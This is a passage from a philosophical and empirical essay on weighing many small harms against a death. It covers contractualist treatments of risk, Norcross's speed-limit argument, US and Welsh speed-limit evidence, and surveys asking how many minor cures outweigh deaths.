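Rüger prefers an *ex post* approach. On this view, we should multiply the strongest complaint anyone would have in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the lowest total.

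This approach gives the expected answers about the hostages, but it is extremely strict about small risks. Suppose *f* is 1. If only one traveller faces the 1-in-30-million risk, the expected complaint against the risk is 0.70 minutes and the complaint against the delay is one minute, so the traveller may take the risk. With two travellers, someone is twice as likely to die, so the expected complaint against the risk rises to 1.40 minutes. The complaint against the delay is still one minute, because we can't add the two delays together. On this approach, we should therefore delay both travellers, although each would be better off taking the risk.

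With 30 million travellers, the expected complaint against the risk is about 13 million minutes. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends judging by outcomes as a viable option, but recognises that this approach seems to prohibit a range of valuable activities that most people consider permissible.

Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) proposes a third view, which discounts complaints only by objective risk, meaning chance that exists in the world and not just in our ignorance. On this view, the children whose genes doom them have full complaints whether or not we can name them, and so does the hostage in the ordinary glass box. This avoids two of the objections to Frick's version.

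But it is hard to say which everyday risks are objective. If the causes of a crash are already in place when the driver sets off, there may be no objective chance, only things the driver doesn't know. The victim would then have a full complaint, as on the *ex post* view. Rüger thinks it is a serious weakness for a moral theory to depend on whether such chances exist. Dougherty had considered a related reply to his own argument, and objected that a driver could still be blameworthy for taking a risk that exists only relative to the evidence.

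### Limited aggregation with risks

People who add up only serious enough losses have the same problem, because they also think that no number of headaches outweighs a death. Lazar sets four tests for extending limited aggregation to risk:

1. If the harms are similar enough to count against each other, small risks to many people can outweigh a large risk to one. Removing a one-in-ten-million risk of death for each of more than five million people can come before removing one person's 50 percent risk.
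2. No number of trivial harms should outweigh a high risk of death.
3. Enough trivial harms can outweigh a sufficiently low risk of death.
4. It can be permissible to begin a long series of choices that each carry a low risk of death, even when someone will very probably die by the end.

The obvious method is to value each option in every possible situation and then average those values, weighted by probability. Lazar shows that this gives strange results. Suppose one person has a 99 percent chance of dying unless we help, and helping will delay everyone in a crowd by a minute. In the 1 percent of cases where the person would have survived anyway, no life is at stake and the minutes count in full. At *f* = 1, about 2.1 billion delays would outweigh the 99 percent risk, although no number of them would outweigh a certain death.

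Another method discounts each person's claim by its probability before deciding which claims count. Voorhoeve's tentative cut-off, a third of a year against 40 years, is a ratio of about 1 to 121. If the same ratio applies to risks, a lost minute counts against an expected loss of up to 121 minutes, which is the expected loss from a 1-in-174,000 risk of losing 40 years. One minute therefore counts against the risk in the travellers' bargain, and the answer depends on *f* as it does under full aggregation.

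The cut-off is awkward when small risks are repeated. No number of one-minute delays can outweigh one person's 1-in-100,000 risk of death, but 106 delays can outweigh a 1-in-200,000 risk. If the same person faces that smaller risk a thousand times, the total risk is roughly 1 in 200. A rescuer who decides case by case would prevent the delays each time, while one who decides on the whole policy would protect the person.

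Lazar thinks that limited aggregation can pass the tests. He considers five versions and prefers the last, which takes account of both people's prospects and what finally happens to them.

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that the view has unacceptable implications when people face a series of choices that involve risk. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same difficulty arises without any risk. Wu traces it to principles about how choices made at different times should fit together, and thinks we should reject those principles instead. Rejecting them would help Lazar only if people can accept that splitting up a decision sometimes changes what they ought to do.

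### Headaches and speed limits

Norcross had already used everyday risk against his critics in *Comparing Harms*, where he compares two claims. "Life for headaches" is the claim that we may kill an innocent person to prevent some finite number of headaches. "Lives for convenience" is the claim that the United States has no moral duty to impose a national speed limit of 50 mph or less, even though such a limit would very probably save many lives each year and its main drawback would be inconvenience. Most people accept the second claim and reject the first. Readers who respond by supporting a 50 mph limit face the same question about 40 mph, then 30 mph, and then a ban on private cars.

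Norcross considers eight differences that might justify treating the claims differently. Two concern the victims' identity. We can't say who will die because of a higher speed limit, and there may be no fact about who would otherwise have lived. Norcross answers the first point with the example of a governor who learns that a few people have survived a disaster in New York and orders a hydrogen bomb dropped on the city. The governor isn't excused by the fact that nobody will ever know who the survivors were.

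For the second, he imagines that a president has set a computer to spare one of two condemned prisoners at random. The vice president unplugs it, and both die. Nobody can say which prisoner would have lived, but one of them still died because of what the vice president did.

Norcross thinks such differences may affect our feelings. Many people donate when they see a sick child on television, but news of a disaster that threatens thousands of children doesn't bring in thousands of times as much money.

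Three more differences hold for only some of the victims, who elect the governments that set speed limits, benefit from faster roads, or choose to travel despite the risk. Only about 39 percent of eligible voters took part in the 1994 congressional elections, speed limits weren't an issue in the campaign, and children can't vote. Pedestrians who are hit get nothing from a higher limit, and extra exhaust fumes kill people who never go near a car. Norcross adds that killing a headache sufferer would seem no better if we cured the victim's headache first. Many children don't choose to travel by car, and adults may need to drive to buy food or see a doctor.

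A sixth suggestion is that higher speed limits make deaths only very likely, not certain. But forcing the victim in the headache case to play Russian roulette with 999 of 1,000 chambers loaded is hardly better than making their death certain.

The last two differences are more serious. Someone who raises a speed limit at most lets the victims die, rather than killing them, and doesn't intend their deaths. Norcross replies that these differences could explain why one claim is true and the other false only if killing one person were worse than letting any number of people die. If killing is, say, a hundred times worse than letting die, and a certain amount of convenience justifies letting one person die, then a hundred times as much should justify killing one.

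He tests the extreme view with a case that combines both differences. A bomb will destroy all life on Earth at noon if its trigger detects anyone in Disneyland. Dick has wandered in by mistake and can't be warned in time, so the only way to save everyone else is for Jane to shoot him. If she doesn't, she kills nobody and intends no deaths, but everybody dies, including Dick, so surely it can't be worse for her to shoot.

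Someone could reply that killing isn't infinitely worse than letting die, but that convenience is the wrong kind of reason for killing. Norcross's final case answers this better. Fred has the only cure for an outbreak of headaches in a nearby town and is running for the last train that will get him there in time. He passes a baby drowning in a pond. If he keeps running, he neither kills the baby nor intends its death, but leaving it seems about as bad as killing someone to cure the headaches. So the distinction between killing and letting die can't be the main reason people reject the headache claim.

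The baby also differs from the victims of speed limits in that it is certain to die and gains nothing from Fred's journey. Norcross mostly tests the differences one at a time, and the bomb in New York offers no benefit to the people it kills. Even if no single difference excuses the deaths, several together might. Someone who drives to the pharmacy runs a small risk for their own benefit, and no one kills them. Norcross relies on our approval of that trip in his later argument.

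Most drivers have all these excuses, but people who gain nothing from faster roads don't. The *ex ante* view gives a way to weigh their complaints. Suppose a higher limit saves each driver a minute and raises the risk to a woman who never travels by road. If her extra risk of losing 40 years is one in 30 million, she loses 42 seconds of life on average, less than each driver gains when *f* is 1. If it is one in ten million, she loses about two minutes, and pairwise comparison forbids the higher limit however many drivers there are. A full aggregator would weigh her two minutes against the drivers' total gain and could still favor raising the limit.

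## Speed limits: where governments trade lives against minutes

When a government sets a speed limit, it also decides how many hours of saved driving time it will trade for a death. Legislators rarely put it that way, but economists can calculate the rate afterwards from the time a new limit saved and the number of additional deaths.

In 1974 the US Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph to save fuel. This was lower than the daytime limit in any state at the time. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph, but only on rural interstates, the motorways outside towns. Forty states did so at once.

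### What 65 miles an hour cost

Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimated that the new limit made traffic about 2 mph (3.5 percent) faster and raised fatality rates by roughly 35 percent. In the 21 states they studied, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death.

Ashenfelter and Greenstone describe the method again in a shorter paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004). They compared those 21 states with seven that kept the old limit, from 1982 to 1993. Within the same states, they also compared rural interstates with urban interstates and other main rural roads, where the limit had to stay at 55.

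Drivers slow down in snow and around roadworks, so dangerous roads often have slow traffic, and in the raw data speed and deaths were almost unrelated. To measure how speed affects deaths, Ashenfelter and Greenstone therefore used only the differences in speed that came from the change in the law. They found that a 10 percent rise in deaths went with a cut in driving time of about 1 percent.

Between 1982 and 1986, people in the 21 states spent 6.1 billion hours driving on rural interstates, and 5,187 people died there. A 10 percent increase in deaths would be 519, and a 1 percent cut in driving time would save 61 million hours, or about 118,000 hours for each extra death. The estimates in the two papers differ slightly, but all are near 125,000 hours.

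At the average wage in those states, $12.33 an hour, 125,000 hours are worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars. They also equal 14.3 years. The average victim of a fatal American crash lost 37.3 years of life, by the figure Hauer used in 1994, so each death took away more than two and a half times the 14.3 years that faster traffic saved.

(These are hours of driving, which Ashenfelter and Greenstone calculated from miles driven and average speeds, so a car with two people in it counts only once. With 1.52 people in each car, the occupancy in the USDOT example of the level crossing, the saving rises to about 21.7 years per death.)

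Even with the passengers included, the time saved would make up for the lives lost only if *f* were above 1.7, which would mean that sitting in a car was much worse than being dead. For each hour of travel, people on the road saved about two minutes and lost three to four minutes of life expectancy. Most drivers presumably lost less than that, because they were more careful than the average, which includes drunk drivers.

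The time saved was about 11.4 million minutes per death. A legislator who thought that was a fair exchange would certainly let one person with 40 years left die to save 30 million people a minute each.

### Whether the states meant it

Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat the $1.54 million as an upper bound on what voters in these states were willing to pay to prevent a death. A state that raised its limit and gained $1.54 million worth of time for each extra death must have valued preventing that death at no more than $1.54 million, and possibly at much less. The seven states that kept 55 mph presumably valued it more highly, so the upper bound doesn't apply to them.

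The argument depends on legislators knowing what they were trading and choosing what a typical voter wanted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find this plausible because the National Research Council had published a well-known report on the 55 mph limit in 1984, and because none of the states later changed its mind. But a legislator can read a report, hear from a hundred constituents who are tired of driving at 55 and from none who expect to die in a crash, and vote accordingly. Such a vote shows which losses people complain about beforehand, and is weaker evidence that anybody weighed the lives against the time and thought the time worth more.

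The $1.54 million estimate is also uncertain, with a sampling error that might be around a third of its value. When Ashenfelter and Greenstone repeated the calculation for each state separately, the results ran from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, though chance alone could explain a spread that wide. The average across states was $1.14 million, but the three states with statistically significant results averaged $2.31 million. If each state had been a separate study and journals had published only the significant ones, the published average would have been about twice the average for all the states. Ashenfelter and Greenstone suspect that selective publication inflates other estimates of the value of a statistical life, which would include some that governments use.

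### Gains for the driver, losses for everyone else

van Benthem (2011), in *Do We Need Speed Limits on Freeways?*, objects that comparing states in this way leaves too much out. All seven states that kept the old limit are in the Northeast. A bad winter in the Midwest would raise deaths in the other group and look like an effect of the new limit. Van Benthem instead compared similar highways within California, Oregon and Washington, using the increases of 1987 and 1996, and allowed for such things as weather, daylight and traffic.

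Van Benthem found that raising the limit by 10 mph made traffic 3 to 4 mph faster and increased fatal accidents by 34 to 60 percent. The higher limit also raised carbon monoxide around the affected roads by 14 to 25 percent, and the rate of fetal deaths late in pregnancy by 9 percent. The health damage from the extra pollution cost about as much as the road deaths. Van Benthem estimated the total costs to society at three to ten times the benefits.

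Yet many drivers still came out ahead. A driver who considers only their own time, fuel and safety gains from the higher limit if they value a statistical life at $6.0 million or less, which was within the usual range when van Benthem was writing. Someone who counts everybody's losses would have to value it at less than $0.9 million, which was far below that range. (The $6.0 million is not as far from Ashenfelter and Greenstone's result as it looks. Their own estimates for California and Oregon were $4.75 million and $5.41 million.)

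The difference between those two thresholds is the harm to people who didn't choose the speed, both those in the other car and those who live beside the road and breathe the fumes. The figures therefore include a great many people like the last section's woman who never travels by road, each with the same objection to a higher limit. Someone who adds up all the gains and harms would also object, because the total is negative at the usual monetary values. On van Benthem's numbers, the states raised their limits even though the conveniences did not outweigh the deaths. A 65 mph limit therefore doesn't prove, as is often claimed, that society lets enough small conveniences outweigh a death.

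### The Welsh forecast

The Welsh government, by contrast, lowered the default limit on restricted roads from 30 mph to 20 mph on 17 September 2023. Restricted roads are mostly streets with closely spaced street lights. The length of road with a 20 mph limit grew from about 870 km to about 13,000 km. In a representative survey of 1,000 people in 2020, 81 percent supported the idea, but 53 percent of the 6,018 people who chose to answer an online consultation in 2021 opposed it.

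Officials had published a forecast the year before, in the Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order* (2022). It is unusually useful here because it sets out deaths, injuries and minutes side by side. They started from the casualties on 30 mph roads and applied a formula, known as the power law, that relates casualties to speed:

new casualties = old casualties × (new speed / old speed)^α

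The exponent α is larger for worse injuries, so a drop in speed prevents a larger share of deaths than of slight injuries. Officials assumed that free-flowing traffic would slow from 31 mph to 26 mph. For deaths, α is 2.6, and (26/31)^2.6 is about 0.63, so deaths should fall by about 37 percent. For slight injuries, officials used average speeds, which include time spent at junctions and in queues.

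| Casualties on 30 mph roads | Yearly average, 2015–19 | α | Forecast reduction a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 28 | 2.6 | 9 | 1 to 15 |
| Serious injuries | 453 | 1.5 | 98 | 62 to 130 |
| Slight injuries | 2,844 | 1.0 | 219 | 198 to 299 |

The estimates for deaths vary widely because the research behind the formula gives a range of 0.3 to 4.9 for α for deaths. The yearly reductions are averages over 30 years.

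But officials also expected average speeds on the affected roads to fall from 22.2 mph to 19.5 mph, adding 22 seconds to each mile. Since most trips include only a few miles of such roads, the average trip would take just under a minute longer. About 95 percent of trips would be delayed by less than two minutes, and 0.3 percent by more than five.

Officials then put a price on each effect over 30 years. The table gives their totals in millions of pounds, in 2022 prices.

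| Effect | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Road safety | +1,391 | +480 to +2,494 |
| More walking and cycling | +505 | +189 to +947 |
| Emissions | +4.5 | +2 to +8 |
| Longer journeys | −6,351 | −8,884 to −2,745 |
| Signs, publicity and other direct costs | −32.5 | |
| **Total** | **−4,483** | |
| **Total without longer journeys** | **+1,868** | |

Officials valued the lost minutes at more than four times the deaths and injuries prevented. The law would have a net benefit, of about £670 million, only if the cost of time were at the bottom of its range and every benefit at the top. Officials also listed benefits they had not priced, such as less noise and busier shops, but thought these unlikely to make up the difference.

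### The same forecast in years

That result depends heavily on the monetary values used. Officials valued a death at £1.65 million in 2010 prices, which is £4.71 for each hour of life when spread over 40 years. An hour of commuting counted as a loss of £9.95, more than twice as much, and an hour of other private travel as a loss of £4.54.

Counting in years avoids this. At the official prices, 98 serious injuries count as about 11 deaths, and 219 slight ones as about two. Serious injuries here range from deep cuts to paralysis. Adding the nine deaths brings the forecast to the equivalent of about 22 deaths a year, or some 870 years of life if each victim had 40 years left. Injuries make up more than half of that total, so the trade is largely between injuries and minutes.

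On the other side, officials expected 22 million extra hours of driving in 2023. With passengers included, based on their figures for how many people travel in each kind of vehicle, the total is about 37 million hours, or 4,200 years. The two sides balance if *f* is about 0.21, or about 0.28 if the gains from walking and cycling are included.

So someone who simply adds everything up should support the Welsh law if a minute of delay is less than about a quarter as bad as a minute of life lost, and oppose it if the delay is much worse than that. They should oppose it if they use 0.56, the value of *f* implied by American prices for local travel. But a third or less was a reasonable figure for a passenger who doesn't much mind the wait, and the dispute about whether travellers notice small delays at all concerns these same trips.

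The Welsh government accepted about 190 years of delay for each death, or its equivalent in injuries, that it expected to prevent. The American states accepted one death for every 22 years of time saved. The American figure leaves out injuries, and rural motorways differ from streets with schools on them, but neither difference is likely to explain a factor of nine. If a life and a minute are worth the same in both places, at most one of these decisions can be right.

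### Why the minutes got a line of their own

The table has two totals because the government was rewriting its rules for judging transport projects. Officials worried that the monetary value placed on travel time could outweigh everything else and lead to decisions that conflicted with the government's health and climate aims. The draft rules therefore required them to calculate the effect on journey times separately, so that ministers could decide how much weight it deserved. Each pound spent or lost brought 30 pence of benefit with journey times included and £58.40 without them.

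The officials' reason for leaving the minutes out was that the minutes conflicted with the government's objectives, not that each person would lose so little. The omission looks like limited aggregation, on which losses as small as a minute don't count against a death, but the second total leaves out long delays as well as short ones, including £1.6 billion in lost working time for businesses. It also keeps the £32.5 million for signs and publicity, about £10 for each person in Wales, which is surely as trivial a loss to each of them as a few minutes.

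Neither the total that includes journey times nor the one that omits them can explain why the limit should be 20 mph. Officials tested several possible falls in average speed, from half a mile an hour to nearly six. With journey times included, every fall produced a net loss, and the smallest fall produced the smallest loss, so leaving the limit alone would apparently have been best. Without journey times, the power law predicts fewer casualties at every lower speed, so 15 mph would beat 20 and 10 would beat 15. To arrive at a limit between these extremes, someone has to give the minutes a weight above zero but below the official price.

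Discounting had already tilted the comparison a little in the law's favour. Following Treasury rules, officials discounted effects on health by 1.5 percent a year and everything else by 3.5 percent. After 30 years, a pound's worth of health counts for 64 pence and a pound's worth of time for 36. If they had applied the higher rate to deaths and injuries too, the £1,391 million for road safety would have been about a quarter lower, and the last row of the table would also have been lower. But the advantage from the lower rate was not nearly enough to change the sign of the first total.

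### Results since 2023

Drivers slowed down, but by less than officials had assumed. Average speeds on main through roads with the new limit fell by 3.8 mph, according to the *20mph National Monitoring Report* (2025) from Transport for Wales, the government's transport body. The share of vehicles travelling at 24 mph or less rose from 20.8 to 54.0 percent.

Casualties fell by more than officials had forecast. The Welsh Government's press release of 29 October 2026, *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall*, reports that casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads were 35 percent lower from April to June 2026 than in the same months of 2023, before the change. (Statisticians count the two kinds of road together because most 30 mph roads became 20 mph roads.) *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026) reports a drop from 584 to 378. That is 206 fewer casualties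 in three months, which at the same rate would be about 800 fewer in a year, compared with the forecast of 326.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to the limit. Collisions on these roads had been declining for a decade. Lee Waters, the former minister behind the law, told Browning that casualties had not fallen on English roads or on the Welsh roads that kept their limits. That was roughly true up to the end of 2024, the period covered by *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), a report by Senedd Research, the Welsh Parliament's research service. The report compares yearly averages up to the second quarter of 2023 with those up to the end of 2024.

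| Change in casualties | Wales | England | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| All casualties, 20 and 30 mph roads | −23.8% | −5.2% | +3.1% |
| All casualties, other roads | +4.4% | −3.1% | −6.4% |
| Killed or seriously injured, 20 and 30 mph roads | −11.0% | +0.3% | +8.0% |

But it can't be true of the spring of 2026. Casualties on all Welsh roads were then down 25 percent on 2023. The 20 and 30 mph roads had about half of all casualties before the change, so casualties on the other roads must have fallen by about 14 percent. The limit probably explains much of the difference between that and the 35 percent fall on the 20 and 30 mph roads, and something else explains the rest.

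Deaths and serious injuries, which matter most to the comparison with minutes, have fallen by less than the headline figure. The forecast implied a fall of about 22 percent, but the recorded fall by the end of 2024 was 11 percent. One police force, Dyfed-Powys, had started to classify injuries from a fixed list, which tends to cause some slight injuries to be recorded as serious. Adjusting for this brings the fall to 17.4 percent. South Wales Police made the same switch in November 2025. *Wales has just had its fewest spring road crashes on record* (Peters, 2026) reports that statisticians have also queried that force's injury records in the latest figures.

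The death counts are still too small to show much about the effect of the change in limit. On all Welsh roads, 96 people died in 2022, 84 in 2024 and 91 in 2025, according to the Welsh Government, which warns against reading much into such changes. Its *Police recorded road casualties with adjusted severities, by speed limit* shows that yearly deaths on 20 and 30 mph roads ranged from 24 to 35 between 2015 and 2018, years before the limit changed. A forecast reduction of nine deaths a year is smaller than the difference between those figures. Seven people died on these roads in the first three months of 2024 and six in the same months of 2025, as Peters notes in *Welsh road crashes rise slightly*.

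A rough calculation suggests that it would take about three years of data before and after the change to tell a real fall in deaths from luck. If deaths really fell from 28 a year to 19, chance would still move the difference between one year before and one year after by about seven either way, so a fall of nine could easily be luck. Over three years, the expected fall is 27 and chance would move it by about 12, which is just about convincing. Transport for Wales has said that it needs at least three years of collision data, and those three years ended in September 2026.

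In February 2026 the government promised an initial evaluation report that year, an interim one in 2027 and a final one in 2029. The initial report doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. In a reply in May, the Welsh Government (2026) said that the independent evaluator would start the second stage of its work in October and then assess whether the traffic volume data were good enough to use. Without such data it is hard to add up the hours people have lost, so for now only one side of the 2022 table has been compared with what happened.

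### What a fall in casualties can settle

The deputy transport minister, Mark Hooper, said that every one of the latest figures "represents someone who has avoided injury, or death". That is probably true of many of them, but nobody can identify these people. The law spared statistical victims, like those in Norcross's comparison of speed limits with headaches.

Evidence of this sort can show that one of the premises was wrong. If casualties had not fallen, nobody would have had a reason to accept the delay, whatever they thought about adding small losses. Since casualties have fallen, people who disagree about the law must disagree about how much the minutes matter. If the law turns out to prevent twice as many deaths and injuries as forecast, the break-even *f* doubles to about 0.42, and some who opposed the law on the 2022 figures should change their minds. Someone who thinks that no number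 of minutes outweighs a death has no such threshold. For them, preventing one death a year, the low end of the forecast, was enough to justify the law.

That person must also explain the policy's exceptions. Welsh councils may keep a 30 mph limit on roads where few people walk or cycle, and since 2024 they have been able to restore it on others. Eventually someone will die on one of those roads who would have survived at 20 mph. A government that acted on the view that minutes never count would allow no such exceptions.

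The *ex ante* view can accept exceptions because it compares prospects, not deaths, but it needs figures that nobody has collected. Under the forecast, each of the 3.1 million people in Wales would on average gain about two and a half hours of life and health a year and lose about 12 hours to extra travelling time. At *f* = 1/3, those 12 hours are as bad as losing four, so the average resident is slightly worse off, though hardly anyone is average. According to Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026), around 400 fewer drivers and passengers were killed or injured on these roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23, so many of the people delayed are also protected.

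The people at the extremes have the strongest claims. Suppose a street cleaner never drives and runs ten times the average risk. The lower limit is worth about 25 hours a year to them. A taxi driver who covers 60 miles of affected streets on 230 days a year loses 84 hours, which at *f* = 1/3 is as bad as losing 28. The two claims are nearly tied, and a slightly busier street or a slightly shorter shift would make the street cleaner's the stronger. The Welsh tables give totals and averages, which are enough for someone who adds up losses. They don't give the largest individual gain and the largest individual loss, which determine the right speed limit on pairwise comparison.

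## What people say when asked to weigh a death against minor harms

Welsh officials knew from the 2020 survey that most people liked the idea of a 20 mph limit, but they didn't know how many minutes of delay those people would accept to prevent a death. Health researchers have asked questions much closer to that one since the 1990s, because health services often have to choose between curing a few people of a severe illness and curing many people of a mild one.

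Researchers usually use a method called the person trade-off. They describe two treatment programmes that cost the same and ask which should get the money. The first might cure 100 people of a fatal illness and the second 100 people of paraplegia. If someone chooses the first, the researchers ask how many cases of paraplegia the second would have to cure to be equally good. Someone who answers 400 is treating one death as equal to four cases of paraplegia.

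Some people answer that no number of cases of a lesser illness would outweigh a death. Someone who accepts full aggregation would never say this, however slight the illness. Luptakova and Voorhoeve imagine an ailment that takes away a thousandth of a healthy year every year from the age of 20 to 80. For a utilitarian, a thousand cases would equal the death of a 20-year-old. A Norwegian committee proposed giving extra weight to people with heavy health burdens, and under its weights it would take three thousand cases.

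Someone who accepts limited aggregation would say that no number of trivial illnesses outweighs a death but would give a number for a serious illness, whereas someone who compares people one at a time would say "no number" for both. Researchers therefore have to ask each person about at least two lesser harms to tell these views apart.

### The surveys

Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (1996), in *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices*, asked 42 economics students how many people they would have to cure of a lesser illness to equal the benefit of saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. For a cyst on a tendon in the hand, which caused a visible bulge and occasional mild pain, seventeen students (40.5 percent) said that no number of cures would be enough. Only two (4.8 percent) said this about a benign growth in the lining of the brain, which caused frequent and often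 debilitating headaches.

The students had also rated how bad various conditions were, and the researchers used these ratings to design choices that should have been ties. For example, a student who rated a bad knee as halfway between death and full health had to choose between curing 20 people's bad knees and saving ten people from appendicitis. But the students' choices put 10 to 100,000 times as much value on treating the severely ill as their own ratings implied. The break-even figures for the 30 million could be off in the same way, because they also depend on how bad a delay is for one person. If *f* is 1, about 21 million lost minutes equal the death, but ten times that is 210 million minutes, and 100,000 times that is 2.1 trillion.

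Asking students about benefit probably understated how many of them would always save the lives. Voorhoeve (2018) points out in *Balancing small against large burdens* that someone can think curing a billion cysts would do more good than saving ten people and still think it wrong to let the ten die.

Pinto-Prades and Lopez-Nicolas (1998) instead asked 83 Spanish students which programme they would choose. A majority preferred a neonatal unit that would save ten newborns to treating a very large number of people, such as 100,000, for moderate pain that didn't limit their activities. But the median student would rather treat 225 people who had extreme pain, some trouble walking and moderate anxiety than save the ten newborns. That number might have been higher if the choice had involved saving ten young adults, since some people think, like McMahan, that a newborn loses less by dying.

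In 2007 Damschroder and colleagues surveyed 827 Americans, chosen to resemble the population. Respondents chose between curing ten people of quadriplegia and curing some number of people, up to a million, of a lesser paralysis. Forty percent always chose the ten when the others had one paralysed foot, but only 7 percent did when the others had paraplegia. Of those who had refused to trade, 59 percent still said no when asked whether any number of people in the world would be enough. The survey didn't include death, and a paralysed foot is a far more serious harm than a cyst.

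A 2015 online survey by Rüger, which Voorhoeve describes, asked whether there was any number of people one should cure of an ailment rather than save one young person's life. About 95 percent of the 532 respondents said no for headaches, and 32 percent said no for paraplegia. Most were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and thousands of others who received the link didn't reply. The respondents had presumably heard of the problem, and some may have had a theory to defend.

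Luptakova and Voorhoeve tried to avoid these problems in their own survey of a paid panel of British adults. Respondents read about a fungal infection that discolours toenails and itches slightly, about paraplegia, and about an autoimmune disorder that kills people within about thirty months on average. They rated how difficult each would be to live with. The researchers dropped 53 people who didn't rank the three in the expected order and made a few other exclusions, which left 389. Respondents then advised a health director whose budget could pay for only one programme. They could name a number, say that some number existed but they didn't know it, or say that no number was large enough.

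| Survey | People asked | Harm to be outweighed | Said "no number" of milder harm | Said "no number" of more serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubel and colleagues | 42 students | 10 deaths | 40.5% (cysts) | 4.8% (severe headaches) |
| Damschroder and colleagues | 827 Americans | 10 cases of quadriplegia | 40% (foot paralysis, up to a million cases) | 7% (paraplegia, up to a million cases) |
| Rüger | 532, mostly philosophers | 1 death | 95% (headaches) | 32% (paraplegia) |
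| Luptakova and Voorhoeve | 389 British adults | 100 deaths | 71% (nail infections) | 13% (paraplegia) |

In all four surveys, people were much more likely to refuse to trade when the lesser harm was milder. This is hard to reconcile with full aggregation, which implies that nobody should refuse, or with strict pairwise comparison, which implies that everybody should refuse in both cases.

Nobody in these surveys was asked about delays, but the answers about toenail infections probably apply to delays too. Even if a toenail infection took away only a thousandth of a year of healthy life each year, someone who had it for 60 years would lose about 22 days, or 31,600 minutes. It would be odd to think that enough lost minutes could outweigh a death but that no number of 22-day losses could.

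### Answers that fit no theory

Luptakova and Voorhoeve sorted their respondents by their pairs of answers. A third fitted limited aggregation, 12 percent fitted full aggregation, and 12 percent always put the fatal disorder first. The remaining 44 percent fitted none of these. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

Most of the 44 percent who fitted no theory still agreed with the majority about trivial harms. Of all respondents, 71 percent said that no number of nail infections would be enough, but only 45 percent fall into the two groups that consistently said so. The other 26 percent must be among those who fitted no theory, and their answers departed from the theories on paraplegia. For the choice between one death and 30 million delays, the 71 percent is therefore more informative than the 33 percent who fitted limited aggregation.

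Most of the departures came from the 39 percent of respondents who gave equal priority to curing 100 people of paraplegia and saving 100 from the fatal disorder. The share was still 29 percent after excluding those who had rated the two conditions within ten points of each other. Another 6 percent would have cured the paraplegia first. One of them explained that people with the fatal disease "will not suffer indefinitely", whereas paralysis would go on for years. This person compared how much people would suffer but left out the years of life lost to death. The survey's wording may have encouraged that, because how difficult an illness is to live with differs from how much someone loses by dying of it.

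Luptakova and Voorhoeve suggest that some of these respondents may agree with Taurek, who thought that a bystander may take the side of anyone whose loss is serious enough. But a person might also say "equal priority" to avoid making a horrible choice. Damschroder and colleagues found that people gave this answer more often if they were outraged by the idea of rationing or less comfortable with numbers. The wording of the question also mattered. When researchers asked which group would benefit more, 43 percent called the programmes equal, but only 12 percent did when reminded that the group they didn't choose would go untreated.

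An answer of "no number" may also be a protest, or a rough way of saying "more than I can think of". Ubel and colleagues found that the numbers students gave were inconsistent. A treatment could seem ten times as beneficial as another in one comparison and a hundred times as beneficial in a different one. People this inconsistent about finite numbers may not mean "no number" literally.

The British survey included an experiment to test whether people were just defending whatever the health service already did. Respondents who were told that the service already covered the fatal disorder said "no number" slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, health and other factors.

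### Deaths against minutes and money

No survey seems to have asked people to choose between one certain death and a brief delay for millions of others, though a few have come close.

Cowell and colleagues (2015), in a study that Voorhoeve discusses, asked 642 British and Norwegian students whether it would be a good idea to take £1 from every rich person, however many there were, if this raised one poor person's income by a large enough amount. A third said yes and also rejected the principle of always putting the worst off first, a combination that resembles limited aggregation. But a rich person may be no worse off for losing £1, so some of these students may have thought there were no losses to add up. Other students may have said no because they objected to taking people's money, however little.

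Transport researchers have studied how people weigh deaths against travel time. Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee (2017), in *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?*, compared how people trade travel time against safety when they choose a route for themselves and when they say what the government should do. In a later paper, *The consumer-citizen duality*, the same researchers write that citizens prefer safety and drivers desire speed. If governments weighed safety against time as citizens do rather than as drivers do, more travellers would therefore have to be delayed to match one death.

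In *Economic valuation of preventing fatal and serious road injuries*, 8,002 people in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands chose between imaginary routes that differed in cost, time and crash risk. Surveys like this are designed to measure how people trade time against small risks. They can help show whether a traveller would accept a 1-in-30-million risk of dying to save a minute, but they provide little evidence of whether the same person would let somebody else die to save everyone a minute.

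People may also refuse because they think the trade is wrong. *Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018) builds on the idea in moral psychology that people find it wrong to trade things from different spheres of life, such as friendship and money. *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to health decisions that set "sacred" human lives against "secular" money. Someone who thinks it wrong to trade deaths against minutes might answer "no number" without having any view about aggregation. But a taboo is less likely to explain the answers about toenails, because both sides of that choice concern health.

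### Picturing 30 million people

People may answer sincerely and still be judging something they can't imagine. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, quotes Broome's view that numbers like tens of billions of people "are beyond intuition". Pummer's example compares two years of excruciating torture for one person with a minute of very mild hangnail pain for each of a vast number of others. Sceptics about such intuitions argue that we would have to imagine billions of years of hangnails to compare the two harms properly, and since we can't, we should not trust our feeling that the torture is worse.

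The same could be true of the 30 million. Someone who tries to picture them may picture a full football stadium instead. If 60,000 people each lose a minute, they lose about 42 days in total, and almost everyone would accept that to save a person with 40 years left. But if a minute of waiting is as bad as a minute of life lost, it would take about 350 stadiums to match the 40 years, and the 30 million would fill 500.

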